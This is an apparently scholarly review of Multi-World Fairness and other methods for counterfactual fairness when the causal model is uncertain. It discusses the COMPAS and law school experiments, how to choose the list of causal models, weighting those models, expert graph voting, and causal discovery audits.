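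Both causal models have two unobserved variables, juvenile criminality (U_J) and adult criminality (U_D), which may be correlated.

| Variable | Form of the equation | Causes in both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile felonies and misdemeanours | Poisson counts | U_J, age, race |
| Prior offences | Poisson count | U_D, age, race |
| Type of crime | One of two types, with a logistic probability | U_D, age, race |
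| COMPAS score | Normal | U_D, age, race |

In one of the two worlds, the COMPAS score also depends directly on other variables, which appear to be the type of crime, the prior offences and the two juvenile counts. The paper's diagram shows these dependencies as dotted arrows. They belong to the first world according to the main text, but to the second according to the caption. This inconsistency doesn't affect training, because both worlds are included with equal weight.

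The extra arrows change the counterfactual COMPAS score for individuals more than they change its average. Suppose that in the world without them, changing a defendant's race lowers the score by 1. In the world with them, the same change might lower it by 0.4 directly and by another 0.3 for each prior offence the defendant would no longer have. If defendants would have two fewer prior offences on average, the average reduction is still 1, but it is 1.9 for a defendant with a long record who would have five fewer. The two worlds differ only in the counterfactual value of this feature, so a classifier that ignored the COMPAS score would have to meet nearly the same fairness requirement in both.

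Russell and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a three-layer neural network, with the same 80/20 split, five runs and 95 per cent rule as before. They plotted test accuracy against ε for δ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. At small δ, both classifiers were clearly more accurate than a constant one, and they approached the accuracy of the unrestricted classifiers as ε increased. At larger δ, the neural network gained more accuracy from the looser constraint than the logistic regression did, although the logistic regression matched it at δ = 0.5 from about ε = 0.13.

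*COMPAS Dataset* counts 3,963 people out of 7,214 who did not reoffend within two years, so a constant classifier that always predicts "no" would be right about 55 per cent of the time. The figure for black and white people alone may be slightly different. A more flexible classifier also seems to gain little on these data. Using all features and no fairness requirement, Duong and colleagues found a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on reoffenders and on everyone else) of 0.660 for logistic regression and 0.665 for gradient boosting, a more flexible method. This may be why the two classifiers matched once the fairness requirement was loose enough.

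The setting at which they matched, ε = 0.13 and δ = 0.5, is a loose standard. If ε applies to the predicted probability of reoffending, this setting allows a defendant's prediction to change by more than 13 percentage points half the time.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The COMPAS data record arrests rather than crimes. The outcome is whether a person was rearrested within two years, according to TIB's *COMPAS, Adult, Law School, Dutch Census*, a data catalogue entry. Kusner and colleagues point out that someone who wasn't arrested may have reoffended without being caught. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, some neighbourhoods also have more policing than others, and not every arrest is for the violent crime that courts most want to predict.

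Differences in policing can reverse a comparison of accuracy. Suppose two groups are the same size and 60 per cent of each reoffend, but police arrest 90 per cent of the reoffenders in one group and 60 per cent in the other. The rearrest rates are then 54 and 36 per cent.

| Classifier | Accuracy in predicting arrests | Accuracy in predicting reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts "yes" for everyone | 45% | 60% |
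| Predicts "yes" only for the heavily policed group | 59% | 50% |

The classifier that treats the groups differently is better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime. The gap in accuracy between the unrestricted and the fair COMPAS classifiers may therefore overstate how much fairness reduces accuracy in predicting crime, because some of the lost accuracy could have come from predicting where police make arrests. We can't tell from the data how much. Law school grades raise a similar problem, since both of Russell and colleagues' causal models include an effect of race on first-year grades that a fair predictor should not reproduce.

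### How strictly the experiments checked fairness

In a dataset of 20,000 people, the 95 per cent rule lets up to 1,000 fail the condition. The rule does not limit how much their predictions change or who they are, so every member of a minority that made up 5 per cent of the data could fail. If the rule applies separately to each of two worlds and different people fail in each, up to 10 per cent could fail in at least one.

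Some exceptions are hard to avoid when a causal model puts no upper limit on exam scores or prior offences. A developer could report who the exceptions are and by how much they exceed the tolerance. Another option is to change the penalty so that it counts only the largest unfairness to any person in each world, instead of the average, as Choi (2020) does in seminar slides at Seoul National University. This is closer to a definition that has to hold for everyone.

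The experiments also tested fairness on new people, but only under the causal models used for training. A small change in predictions therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the classifier would be fair if both models were wrong. Even with only two models, training the classifier under one and testing it under the other would have been more informative.

One conference reviewer asked for tests with many more causal models, because the estimated counterfactuals are likely to depend heavily on how the developer models the unobserved variables. The published paper uses two models for each dataset, so it does not show how quickly accuracy falls as models are added. This is the main practical concern about the method, because each model adds a requirement.

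Another reviewer objected that the paper did not compare the method with any other way of trading accuracy for fairness. The constant and unrestricted classifiers are the two extremes, but they don't show whether Multi-World Fairness does well in between. A simple alternative is to move every prediction halfway towards the average, which halves the counterfactual changes in every world and requires no causal model. For Duong and colleagues' linear predictor of law school grades, this would raise the error from 0.870 to only about 0.886. Multi-World Fairness should do better, because it can use the weight on race to cancel changes instead of shrinking all predictions equally, but the experiments don't measure the advantage.

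### Later tests

No one appears to have published a full reproduction of the two experiments. Choi reran the law school experiment and showed the resulting curves beside the originals, but did not include a table of errors.

Duong and colleagues used a multi-world method as a baseline for their own method, which requires no causal model. Over 100 runs on the law school data, the baseline had an average error of 0.917 and explained 2.5 per cent of the variance. On COMPAS its balanced accuracy was 0.500, no better than chance. The COMPAS result seems to contradict Russell and colleagues' finding that their classifiers clearly outperformed a constant one, but the comparison is weak because the two methods may differ. Duong and colleagues describe the baseline as reducing differences between the predictions of different worlds, whereas Multi-World Fairness compares actual and counterfactual predictions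 within each world. All six of the baseline's average scores on COMPAS are also identical to those of a logistic regression based on a single causal model, so either both classifiers had become nearly constant or the table contains an error.

Duong and colleagues' fairness measures don't test the (ε, δ) condition either. They argue that nobody can verify counterfactuals generated from an uncertain causal model, so they use other measures. Their measure for COMPAS depends on how prediction errors are spread across people, so a classifier that predicted every arrest correctly would get a perfect score, even if the arrests were discriminatory.

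Ball provides the most informative test, because he simulated the data and so knew the true causal model. The model has five groups of ten variables. Each group influences the next, and the sensitive attribute influences the last three groups. Ball trained a neural network with Russell and colleagues' penalty on two wrong causal models, one with extra arrows and one with missing arrows, using a tolerance ε of 0.01.

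| Predictor | Unfairness in the true world | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1.002 | 0.622 |
| Based on the true world | 0.004 | 2.861 |
| Based on the world with extra arrows | 0.164 | 2.442 |
| Based on the world with missing arrows | 0.659 | 1.431 |
| Multi-World Fairness, with both wrong worlds | 0.162 | 4.595 |

The multi-world classifier's unfairness was 0.003 and 0.001 in the two worlds used for training, but more than fifty times higher in the true world. A developer who checked only the training worlds would have concluded that the classifier was almost perfectly fair.

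The classifier was about as fair in the true world as the better of the two single-world predictors, and much fairer than the worse one. A developer who doesn't know which wrong model is closer to the truth might still value this protection, but the classifier's error was 88 per cent higher than that of the better single-world predictor.

Ball also varied the tolerance and found that a much looser one, about 1, made the classifier surprisingly fair in the true world. He left the explanation to future work. When every model on the list is wrong, enforcing fairness more strictly in those models does not necessarily make a classifier fairer in the true world.

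## Which causal models belong on the list

Russell and colleagues promise fair decisions "regardless of which causal 'world' is the correct one", but the promise covers only the models on the list. If a classifier meets the tolerance in every listed world, and one of those worlds is true, then it meets the tolerance in reality. Ball's multi-world classifier was almost perfectly fair in its two training models and much less fair in the true one. This does not contradict the promise, because the true model was not on the list.

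### What the guarantee assumes

The list must include the true causal model, or models close enough to it that a predictor that is fair under them is also fair under the true one. Nobody can list every possible model. Valério and colleagues put the number of possible graphs for ten variables at about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. The law school experiment used two models, though its four variables allow 543 graphs even before anyone adds an unobserved variable or chooses an equation.

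Each listed model must also be complete, with coefficients close to the true ones. For example, the student score could have weights of 0.4 on grades, 0.2 on the exam and −0.3 on race. In the strict world, where race shifts grades by 0.5 and the exam by 1, this score changes by 0.1, which is exactly the tolerance. If the true effect on the exam is 1.1, the change is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.12, which exceeds the tolerance, so the guarantee fails.

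Errors of this size are common. With 500 students in each group and a within-group standard deviation of 1, the estimated gap between the groups has a standard error of about 0.06. A developer can allow for these errors by training with a stricter tolerance. If each shift could be wrong by up to 0.1, the change in this score could be wrong by up to 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the change in the listed worlds would have to stay within 0.04. Russell and colleagues leave the statistical properties of their estimates to future work.

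Finally, the tolerance must hold for people outside the data. In a world with a fixed shift, a linear score changes by the same amount for everyone, so a developer need check only one student. In other worlds the change varies from person to person, so a test supports only a statistical conclusion. If a developer checks 4,000 randomly chosen applicants, about the size of the law school test set, and none exceeds the tolerance, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.075 per cent of all such applicants would exceed it. Those few could still include everyone of some rare type, and the figure does not apply to later applicants who differ from these.

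### What a list covers

A list protects against more models than it contains. Suppose a linear score has weights w on the features and w_a on the sensitive attribute, and meets the tolerance for the shifts β₁, …, β_m:

|w·β_j + w_a| ≤ ε for every j.

Take any weighted average of these shifts, β = Σ p_j β_j, where no p_j is negative and they add up to 1. Because they add up to 1, w_a equals Σ p_j w_a, so

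w·β + w_a = Σ p_j (w·β_j + w_a).

The right-hand side is an average of numbers between −ε and ε, so it also lies between them. So the score stays within the tolerance in every world whose shift is a weighted average of the listed shifts.

The shifts in the strict, grades-allowed and exam-allowed worlds are (0.5, 1), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0). Their weighted averages fill the triangle they form. The shift (0.25, 1) lies on an edge of this triangle, and it changes the score with weights (0.4, 0.2, −0.3) by 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0. The shift (1, 1), where race affects grades twice as much as in the strict world, lies outside the triangle and changes the score by 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.3, three times the tolerance. The shift (0, 0), which represents the view that both gaps are acceptable, is also outside and changes the score by −0.3.

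A list of shifts guarantees nothing beyond these averages. If β lies outside them, then by the separating hyperplane theorem some weights w make w·β larger than w·β_j for every listed world. Let m and M be the smallest and largest values of w·β_j, and set w_a = −(m + M)/2. The changes in the listed worlds then run from −(M − m)/2 to (M − m)/2, while the change at β is larger than (M − m)/2. Rescaling all the weights so that (M − m)/2 equals ε produces a score that passes in every listed world and fails at β. If m = M, any large enough rescaling works. A particular score may still happen to pass outside the triangle. For example, the student score changes by only 0.1 at (0.75, 0.5).

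Nonlinear classifiers lack this protection between listed worlds. The score sin(2πX) does not change when X rises by 0 or by 1, but it can change by 2 when X rises by 0.5. For such classifiers, a developer can limit how steeply the prediction varies. If moving the features by one unit changes the prediction by at most L, and a person's true counterfactual features lie within a distance d of those in some listed world, their prediction changes by at most ε + L × d. With ε = 0.1, L = 0.5 and d = 0.1, this bound is 0.15.

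Mixtures of listed worlds don't need to be listed separately, even for nonlinear classifiers. If some people follow one listed world and the rest follow another, each person's counterfactual comes from one of the two, and the classifier stays within the tolerance in both. So listing the independent and XOR coin worlds covers every mixture of them.

### Where complete models come from

One of Russell and colleagues' conference reviewers objected to the need for complete models. The reviewer wrote that in research on causation, not knowing the true model usually means having only observational data. A developer who already has a list of fully specified candidates has done much of the hard work before the method begins. The researchers replied that experts or causal discovery programs such as PC and FCI could supply the candidates. The reviewer called this reply "somewhat misleading" because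 these programs infer graphs, but not equations, from data.

Later studies support the reviewer's point about discovery. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) ran FCI on the COMPAS data and obtained a class of graphs instead of a single one. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) applied three discovery programs, PC, GES and FCI, to census records that include income. PC drew a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths. GES also drew the direct arrow but found no path from race to income. FCI left the direction of most arrows undetermined, and the only complete path it found from the four attributes of interest began at marital status. Zanna and colleagues do not claim that the three graphs are equally credible.

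Causal discovery programs can also miss most of the links in a graph. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compared the graphs produced by four programs with a benchmark graph for heart failure data. Even if we ignore the direction of the arrows, the most successful program found only 10 of the benchmark's 27 links, and PC and FCI each found 7.

Someone still has to turn the program's output into a causal model. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) points out that completing a partly directed graph requires a modelling choice that the output does not contain. Its fairness analysis assumes linear equations and estimates them by regressing each variable on its parents in the graph.

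The form of the equations can matter even if the graph is right. In one test of recourse, Li and colleagues gave their program the correct graph and 128 observations from which to estimate the equations. With linear equations, 645 of the 995 actions it recommended would have changed the decision. With flexible curves, 888 of 893 would have. The equations may not account for the whole difference, because the search with flexible curves also required a safety margin and measured the effort of actions differently.

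The developer has to choose the form of the equations, but the program can estimate the coefficients. In a linear model with no hidden causes shared by race and the features, the total shift is the gap between the groups' averages. An expert can supply a model of this kind but usually cannot prove that its form is right. The reviewer therefore went too far in concluding that no reasonable setting would make the method feasible.

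A developer who is unsure of the equations could put several versions of them on the list for the same graph, as the law school experiment did on a small scale.

### What can exclude a world

Knowing the order of events rules out many candidates. Of the 543 graphs for the law school variables, 200 remain if none of the other variables can cause race. If first-year grades also cannot affect earlier grades or the entrance exam, 96 remain. Data rule out more, since a graph may imply that two variables are unrelated within some group when they are clearly related, or a fitted model may predict the wrong gap between groups.

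Some worlds pass every such test. The XOR coin world fits any data that the independent world fits, and similar pairs exist for numerical features. Suppose that in the strict world, grades equal 0.5A + U₁ and exam scores equal A + U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are jointly normal with mean 0. In a "reversal world", grades equal 0.5A + (1 − 2A)U₁ and exam scores equal A + (1 − 2A)U₂. Both worlds produce the same distribution of grades and exam scores in each group, because reversing the signs of U₁ and U₂ together leaves their joint distribution unchanged. But in the reversal world, a student well above her group's average would have been equally far below the other group's average had she belonged to that group.

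Few people would believe this, and a developer can reasonably leave the reversal world out because no known process turns the strongest students of one race into the weakest of another. That decision rests on a judgement about how race affects education. Kusner and colleagues advise researchers to treat such judgements as provisional and to revise them if they later measure a hidden variable and the results contradict the model.

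For this reason, Loftus and colleagues recommend unobserved variables with a clear meaning in the subject being studied. If U₁ stands for study skills, a later survey could measure them. The reversal world implies that among students with A = 1, those with better skills get lower grades, so the survey results could refute it. This test would work only if race does not affect the survey's measure of skills. Otherwise the measure would not be a background variable, and the dispute would remain unsettled.

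Zanna and colleagues accept that analysts may exclude implausible causal models on empirical or substantive grounds, as long as they state those grounds. They give no universal rule for choosing which models to compare. The choice depends on evidence, expertise, theory and the purpose of the assessment, so two careful developers could choose different models.

### Long lists, vetoes and omissions

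Some worlds greatly restrict the score's weights, which is a drawback of avoiding these judgements by listing every world the data allow. Suppose the tolerance of 0.1 has to hold for students up to two standard deviations above or below their group's average on both features. In the reversal world, changing A from 0 to 1 shifts grades by 0.5 − 2U₁ and the exam by 1 − 2U₂. Between a student with U₁ = U₂ = −2 and one with U₁ = U₂ = 2, each shift differs by 8. The changes in their scores therefore differ by 8(w₁ + w₂), and both changes must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. For positive weights, w₁ + w₂ can be at most 0.025, compared with 0.6 in the score that passes in the other three worlds.

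The table shows how the list limits the student score if grades keep twice the weight of the exam.

| Worlds on the list | Largest weights on grades and exam |
|---|---|
| Grades-allowed and exam-allowed | No limit |
| These two and strict | 0.4 and 0.2 |
| All three and the shift (0.25, 1) | 0.4 and 0.2 |
| All three and the shift (0, 0) | 0.2 and 0.1 |
| All three and the reversal world | About 0.017 and 0.008 |

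Adding the shift (0.25, 1) has no effect because the list already covers it. Adding (0, 0) halves the weights, although many people hold the view behind it. Adding the reversal world makes the score nearly constant, so a single extreme world can prevent the score from varying much between people.

Li and colleagues show that a single causal graph can rule out every permitted action in recourse. They constructed 100 cases and looked for actions that would work under every graph on a growing list. With 15 graphs, their program found an action in all 100 cases. Adding five more graphs one at a time reduced the number to 95, 66, 38, 9 and 0. No permitted action worked under the last graph in any of the cases, so that graph alone would have reduced the number to 0. The researchers chose the classifier and the order of the graphs to produce this decline.

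In their simulated loan data, the effect of a longer list depended on the options available to applicants. The list grew from four graphs to eight by adding four that reversed the arrow between income and savings. If applicants could increase their savings directly, the number with a recommended action fell from 937 to 922 out of 1,000. If they could not, it fell from 200 to 19. Similarly, adding a world should reduce a fair classifier's accuracy only slightly if the classifier has other features to rely on, but much more if that world limits its use of the only informative ones.

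A shorter list of causal models allows more accurate predictions but weakens the guarantee, and a developer with an interest in the result can exploit this. Suppose ordinary training gives weights of 0.4 on grades and 0.3 on the exam. A developer who wants to keep those weights can do so by omitting the strict world. With a weight of −0.2 on race, the score changes by 0.1 in the grades-allowed world and by 0 in the exam-allowed world, so the classifier passes in both, but in the strict world the score changes by 0.3. Reporting that the classifier is fair in "all worlds considered" would be accurate but misleading.

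Omitting a single arrow can have the same effect. Valério and colleagues simulated people with a sensitive attribute A and two features, then audited a logistic regression under different assumptions about the graph. When the assumptions were correct, about 58 per cent of negative predictions became positive if A changed from 0 to 1. When they wrongly ruled out the arrow from A to the first feature, the figure fell to 0.4 per cent. The 95 per cent interval, from 0 to 6.7 per cent, did little to reveal the error because it reflected only the uncertainty among graphs without the arrow. Fitting more graphs does not correct this error if they all omit the same arrow.

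Zanna and colleagues warn that institutions may play down uncertainty when they want approval for a system and exaggerate it when they want to put off correcting one. Someone who opposes a fairness requirement could add the reversal world to the list, then cite the nearly constant predictions as proof that fairness sacrifices too much accuracy. A good list therefore needs reasons for the models it includes as well as for those it leaves out.

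### Weighting the worlds

A developer could give each world a probability and limit the average unfairness, instead of deciding whether each world belongs on the list. Russell and colleagues considered a related approach, which averages the predictions of classifiers that are each fair in one world. They rejected it because the averaged prediction may be seriously unfair in some or even all of the worlds, and because regulators may require a limit on the worst case.

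Average unfairness can also be small when unfairness in one world is large. The score from the omission example changes by 0.3 in the strict world and stays within the tolerance of 0.1 in the other two. If the developer gives the strict world a probability of 5 per cent, the average excess over the tolerance is only 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Yet if the strict world is true, every student's score changes by three times the tolerance.

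It is also unclear where the probabilities would come from. By Bayes' rule, data change the odds between two worlds only if the data are more probable in one than in the other. Any dataset is as probable in the strict world as in the reversal world, so no amount of student data can change the odds between them. The weights on such worlds can only express the developer's opinion.

Such opinions can do harm. In a test with 500 simulated people and 20 graphs, Li and colleagues required actions to work under graphs that together had at least 80 per cent of the total weight.

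| Weights on the graphs | People with a recommended action | Actions that really worked |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 205 | 162 |
| 80% on the true graph | 236 | 236 |
| 80% on an overoptimistic wrong graph | 258 | 38 |

Accurate weights helped, but misleading weights led to the most recommendations and the fewest successes. The researchers deliberately picked the wrong graph as a stress test, so the last row illustrates a danger rather than a typical result.

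Equal weights aren't neutral either. With 20 equally weighted graphs, the 80 per cent requirement lets an action fail under four of them, and the true graph may be among the four. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, relaxing the requirement from all 20 graphs to 80 per cent raised the number of people with a recommended action from 341 to 436 out of 1,000, but the number of actions that really worked fell from 251 to 184.

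Weighting the causal models makes more sense when they share a graph and differ only in coefficients that data can help to estimate. For this situation, where there may be too many models to list, Russell and colleagues suggest averaging the expected ε-unfairness over them, but they leave the details to future work. When data cannot settle a dispute between models, a developer does better to report the result under each one separately. Li and colleagues suggest something similar for recourse, where each recommendation should come with the total weight of the graphs under which it works and a list of those under which it fails.

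### Factual and moral disagreement

Two people can disagree about a world because they disagree about what race causes or about which of its effects are fair, and Multi-World Fairness treats both disputes the same way. For instance, one person may propose the shift (0, 1) because they think race does not cause the gap in grades, which perhaps comes from regional differences in schools that happen to correlate with race. Another may agree that race causes the gap but propose the same shift because they consider grades a legitimate basis for selection. Both would supply the same counterfactuals, and training would produce the same classifier. But new evidence about regions and schools could lead the first person to withdraw that world, while giving the second no reason to.

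The difference matters when the developer looks for a compromise. Suppose two parties agree that the exam needs correcting for race, but only the first thinks that grades do too. The first party's shift is that of the strict world, (0.5, 1), and the second's is that of the grades-allowed world, (0, 1). To be exactly fair to both, the developer can't use grades at all, although neither party asked for them to be excluded.

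With a tolerance, the classifier can still use grades if it corrects them halfway. If w_a = −w₂ − 0.25w₁, the score changes by 0.25w₁ in the first party's world and by −0.25w₁ in the second's. A tolerance of ε = 0.1 therefore allows a weight on grades of up to 0.4. At that weight, the first party believes that students with A = 1 gain 0.1 from their race, and the second believes that they lose 0.1.

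If the dispute is factual, this is a sensible hedge, because one party is wrong, nobody knows which, and the error is at most 0.1 either way. Later evidence may allow the developer to remove a world and correct grades fully or not at all. If the dispute is moral, no such evidence will arrive, and both parties will still consider the classifier unfair. The institution could openly choose one view, through its policy or the law, and lift the restriction on grades. But with the same weight of 0.4, the losing party would then see an unfairness of 0.2. Halving the larger complaint may be reasonable, but the people responsible for the decision should know that it is a political settlement.

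Real disputes often mix factual and moral questions. Loftus and colleagues say that accepting the Berkeley admissions gap is a judgement call, and that it leaves unexplained why sex is related to the choice of department. Evidence about why women applied to crowded fields could change a person's moral view of the gap, but could not by itself determine that view.

### Lists that others can inspect

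The strongest reason for writing the models down is that other people can then criticise them. Loftus and colleagues argue that researchers who adjust for a variable such as choice of department often rely on causal assumptions without stating them. An explicit model shows these assumptions, and a list of models also shows which alternatives the developer took seriously.

Zanna and colleagues propose a standard document for this purpose, the Causal Card. It records the decision and the fairness claim, the causal models considered, important assumptions and omissions, how far the finding holds across the alternatives, how well the evidence supports the claim, and what the institution did as a result. A university could include a table like the one below for the score with weights (0.4, 0.2, −0.3) and a tolerance of 0.1. The reasons in the table are invented.

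| World | On the list? | Reason | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Yes | Race causes both gaps, and neither is acceptable | 0.1 |
| Grades-allowed | Yes | Some staff consider the gap in grades acceptable | −0.1 |
| Exam-allowed | Yes | Some staff consider the gap in exam scores acceptable | −0.1 |
| Both allowed, with a shift of (0, 0) | No | University policy rejects this view | −0.3 |
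| Reversal | No | No known process would produce it | Up to 2.5 |

The last two rows give critics something specific to dispute. A student with A = 1 could ask why the university rules out a view under which she loses 0.3, and the university would have to defend its policy. Without those rows, she would see only that the classifier had passed in every world.

A card does not specify who may challenge the list or who must respond. Zanna and colleagues say that institutions need a process through which domain experts and the people affected can point out missing mechanisms and have their challenges heard and acted on. They have not tested whether auditors, managers or applicants would understand the cards or use them. Russell and colleagues hoped to take algorithmic fairness "out of the hands of experts", but few applicants could check a set of structural equations. More could judge a plain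 statement of each world's assumptions and how much their own score would change in it.

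## Other ways to handle uncertainty about the causal model

Other methods take the candidate models from a vote among experts, from programs that infer graphs from data, or from a range of possible hidden causes, so a developer does not have to write them by hand. Some of these methods train a fair predictor, while others only measure how unfair an existing predictor could be.

### Averaging over worlds

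Statisticians often handle several candidate models by giving each a probability and averaging their predictions. Russell and colleagues decided against averaging classifiers that are each fair under one causal model, partly because a regulator might want a limit on the worst case.

Suppose the student score has weights of 0.4 on grades and 0.3 on the exam. Exact fairness requires a weight on race (A) of −0.5 in the strict world, −0.3 in the grades-allowed world and −0.2 in the exam-allowed world. If the developer gives these worlds probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 per cent, the averaged score has a weight of −0.45 on race. Changing A from 0 to 1 changes this score by 0.05 in the strict world, −0.15 in the grades-allowed world and −0.25 in the exam-allowed world.

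The same example shows why the regulator is concerned. The three changes add up to zero when weighted by their probabilities, so the developer could truthfully report that the score is fair on average, even though there is a 10 per cent chance that every student with A = 1 loses 0.25.

In any one world, the averaged predictor's unfairness comes entirely from the predictors built for the other worlds. This unfairness is small if those worlds are improbable or imply similar counterfactuals. Averaging would probably do little harm with the two law school models, since Ball found that a predictor built for one was nearly fair in the other. It does the most harm when the worlds imply conflicting counterfactuals, which is also when a developer most needs help.

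### Voting on the arrows

In *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models*, Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018) combine graphs from several experts before making any predictions. Each expert supplies a complete causal model of the same variables and need not consider fairness. A decision-maker then chooses the sensitive attribute A and follows three steps.

1. Vote on the arrows. Each expert's graph counts as a yes or no vote on every possible arrow, and the decision-maker applies a rule such as majority voting.
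2. Remove A and all its descendants from the resulting graph.
3. Combine the predictions. Each expert's model gives a distribution for the score based only on the remaining features, averaging over everything that the decision-maker removed. The decision-maker then merges these distributions, for example by averaging their means.

The removal step relies on Kusner and colleagues' lemma that a predictor is fair if it uses only variables that do not descend from A. The method does not pool the experts' equations into one set, because two experts' equations for the same variable may have different inputs.

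Combining experts' causal graphs by majority vote on each arrow can produce a loop, even if no expert's graph contains one. Suppose one expert thinks that jobs affect study and study affects stress. A second thinks that study affects stress and stress affects jobs, and a third thinks that stress affects jobs and jobs affect study. Each arrow gets two of the three votes, and together they form a loop.

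Zennaro and Ivanovska cite a theorem from 2014 by Bradley, Dietrich and List, which shows that no clever voting rule can avoid this kind of problem. With three or more variables, no rule can do all of the following:

- accept any loop-free graphs that the experts might draw
- always produce a loop-free graph
- decide each arrow only by the votes on that arrow, without favouring yes or no
- avoid simply copying one expert's graph.

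Zennaro and Ivanovska drop the third requirement. They consider the arrows in order of their distance from the prediction, and add an arrow that won its vote only if it doesn't complete a loop. In the example, the last arrow considered is left out even though it has a majority. This description is the one to implement, not the printed pseudocode, which adds an arrow if it wins the vote *or* completes no loop.

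Their example is a university department that scores PhD applicants. Two professors, Alice and Bob, each draw a causal graph of age, gender, previous department, final mark, job experience and cover letter quality. Both think that gender affects job experience and that previous department affects the final mark. Alice, who has read about the Berkeley admissions figures, adds an arrow from gender to previous department. Bob uses age in his score, and Alice does not. The head of department treats gender as sensitive and keeps an arrow only if a strict majority of the experts vote for it, which here means both.

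Zennaro and Ivanovska show in *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation* (2018) that the order of the steps changes the result. If the head of department removes descendants from each graph before the vote, Alice's arrow rules out the department and the mark, so the score can use only the cover letter. If the vote comes first, it removes Alice's arrow, and the score can use all three.

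Removing descendants first gives a score that is exactly fair in both professors' models. Voting first guarantees fairness only in the pooled graph, which neither professor drew. In Alice's equations, everyone of one gender comes from the same department. If such an applicant had been of the other gender, they would have had a 30 per cent chance of coming from a different department with a mark 0.2 lower. The pooled score uses both department and mark, so it can still depend on gender if Alice's model is right.

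Zennaro and Ivanovska's published test compares a woman and a man with otherwise identical records. Alice's original model gave the woman a score of 4.720 and the man 2.720, and Bob's gave them 3.340 and 2.840. After voting and removal, both applicants get 3.022 from Alice's model and 2.312 from Bob's, for an average of 2.667. But both applicants have the same department and mark, so the test does not cover the effect of gender that Alice added to her graph.

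Removal also discards a lot of information, as Zennaro and Ivanovska acknowledge. In the law school data, race affects both earlier grades and exam scores, so both would be removed. Multi-World Fairness can keep using such features by subtracting some of the influence of race. If removal comes before the vote, one careless expert who draws too many arrows from A can leave the predictor with no features, while voting first lets the majority overrule the only expert who is right.

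### Predicting from a partly known graph

Developers can also infer causal graphs from data. Causal discovery programs commonly search for variables that are unrelated once other variables are held fixed, but several graphs can explain the same pattern. For example, A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply that A and C are unrelated among people with the same B. The program therefore returns A – B – C, a partly directed graph that represents all three.

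Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, showed how to apply Kusner and colleagues' lemma to a partly directed graph, which represents a set of possible causal graphs. They sort the features into definite descendants of A, definite non-descendants, and possible descendants, which descend from A in only some of those graphs. A predictor that uses only definite non-descendants is exactly fair in every graph in the set.

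A program could sort the features by listing all the graphs, but there may be far too many. Zuo and colleagues instead look at the neighbours of A that could begin a causal path to a given feature, leaving out paths that contain a shortcut. The feature is a definite descendant if the graph already shows an arrow from A to one of these neighbours. It is also a definite descendant if two of these neighbours have no link to each other, even if the directions of their links to A are unknown. If two unlinked neighbours both caused A, they would leave a recognisable pattern in the data and the graph would already show those arrows, so A must cause at least one of them.

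The uncertainty about descendants disappears if nothing in the graph causes A, which is usually a safe assumption for race or sex. Suppose the program finds A → B – C, with no link between A and C. If C caused B, then A and C would be two unlinked causes of B, and the program would have detected that pattern in the data. So B must cause C, and C descends from A. Zuo and colleagues prove that this reasoning always determines whether a feature descends from A. Some arrows between the other features may remain undirected, but the developer can choose the same fair features as someone who knew the whole graph.

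The test of the method used 100 random linear models for each of several sizes and took the partly directed graph from the true graph, without running a discovery program. These are the average results for models with ten variables, in which other variables could cause A.

| Features used | Average change in prediction when A changes | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.288 | 0.621 |
| All except A | 0.200 | 0.637 |
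| Definite non-descendants and possible descendants | 0.023 | 1.031 |
| True non-descendants | 0 | 1.065 |
| Definite non-descendants only | 0 | 1.137 |

Fairness increased the error much less in real data on 395 school pupils, where the task was to predict mathematics grades and sex was the sensitive attribute. The program found only four descendants of sex: going out, study time, and drinking on workdays and at weekends. Leaving these out raised the error from 3.490 to 3.509. In the law school data, no features would remain after removing the descendants of the sensitive attributes, so the same method would give everyone the same prediction.

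This approach needs no structural equations, which avoids many of the disputes about hand-written models. But it cannot use a combination such as X − 2A, in which the influence of A cancels out. It also assumes that the variables have no hidden common causes. Discovery programs usually assume as well that if one variable directly affects another, the two are statistically dependent. This assumption fails in the XOR coin world, where A affects X but the two are independent in the data, so a program would label X safe to use.

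Chikahara uses coarser graphs in which each node is a group of variables, because programs can infer the relations between these groups more reliably. Chikahara aims for interventional fairness, a weaker standard than counterfactual fairness that experiments can check but that does not protect each individual.

### Auditing a classifier across many graphs

Valério and colleagues use discovered graphs to audit an existing classifier rather than to train a fairer one. Their method, Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty, has five steps.

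1. Experts state constraints on the graph, such as "nothing causes race" or "there is no arrow from age to sex".
2. The program draws many random samples from the training data, with replacement, and runs a discovery algorithm on each. This resampling, called bootstrapping, shows how much the graph depends on the particular people in the data.
3. It lists every complete graph that is consistent with each result.
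4. It fits linear equations to each graph.
5. It calculates each test person's counterfactual features under each graph and runs the classifier on them.

The audit computes two rates for each graph. The positive switch rate is the share of negative predictions that become positive when A changes, and the negative switch rate is the share of positive predictions that become negative. For each rate, the audit reports the mean across graphs and the interval that contains 95 per cent of the values. These rates count changed decisions, so they capture small shifts near a cut-off that a tolerance on scores can miss.

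The audit also measures how much the graphs disagree. If an arrow appears in a share p of the graphs, its entropy is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

Valério and colleagues add up the entropies of all the arrows that appear in at least one graph and divide by the number of those arrows times log 2, so the result runs from 0 to 1. An arrow found in half the graphs has an entropy of 1 on this scale, and one found in 90 per cent has about 0.47. They also calculate the entropy for A and its descendants alone, since other arrows matter less to the audit.

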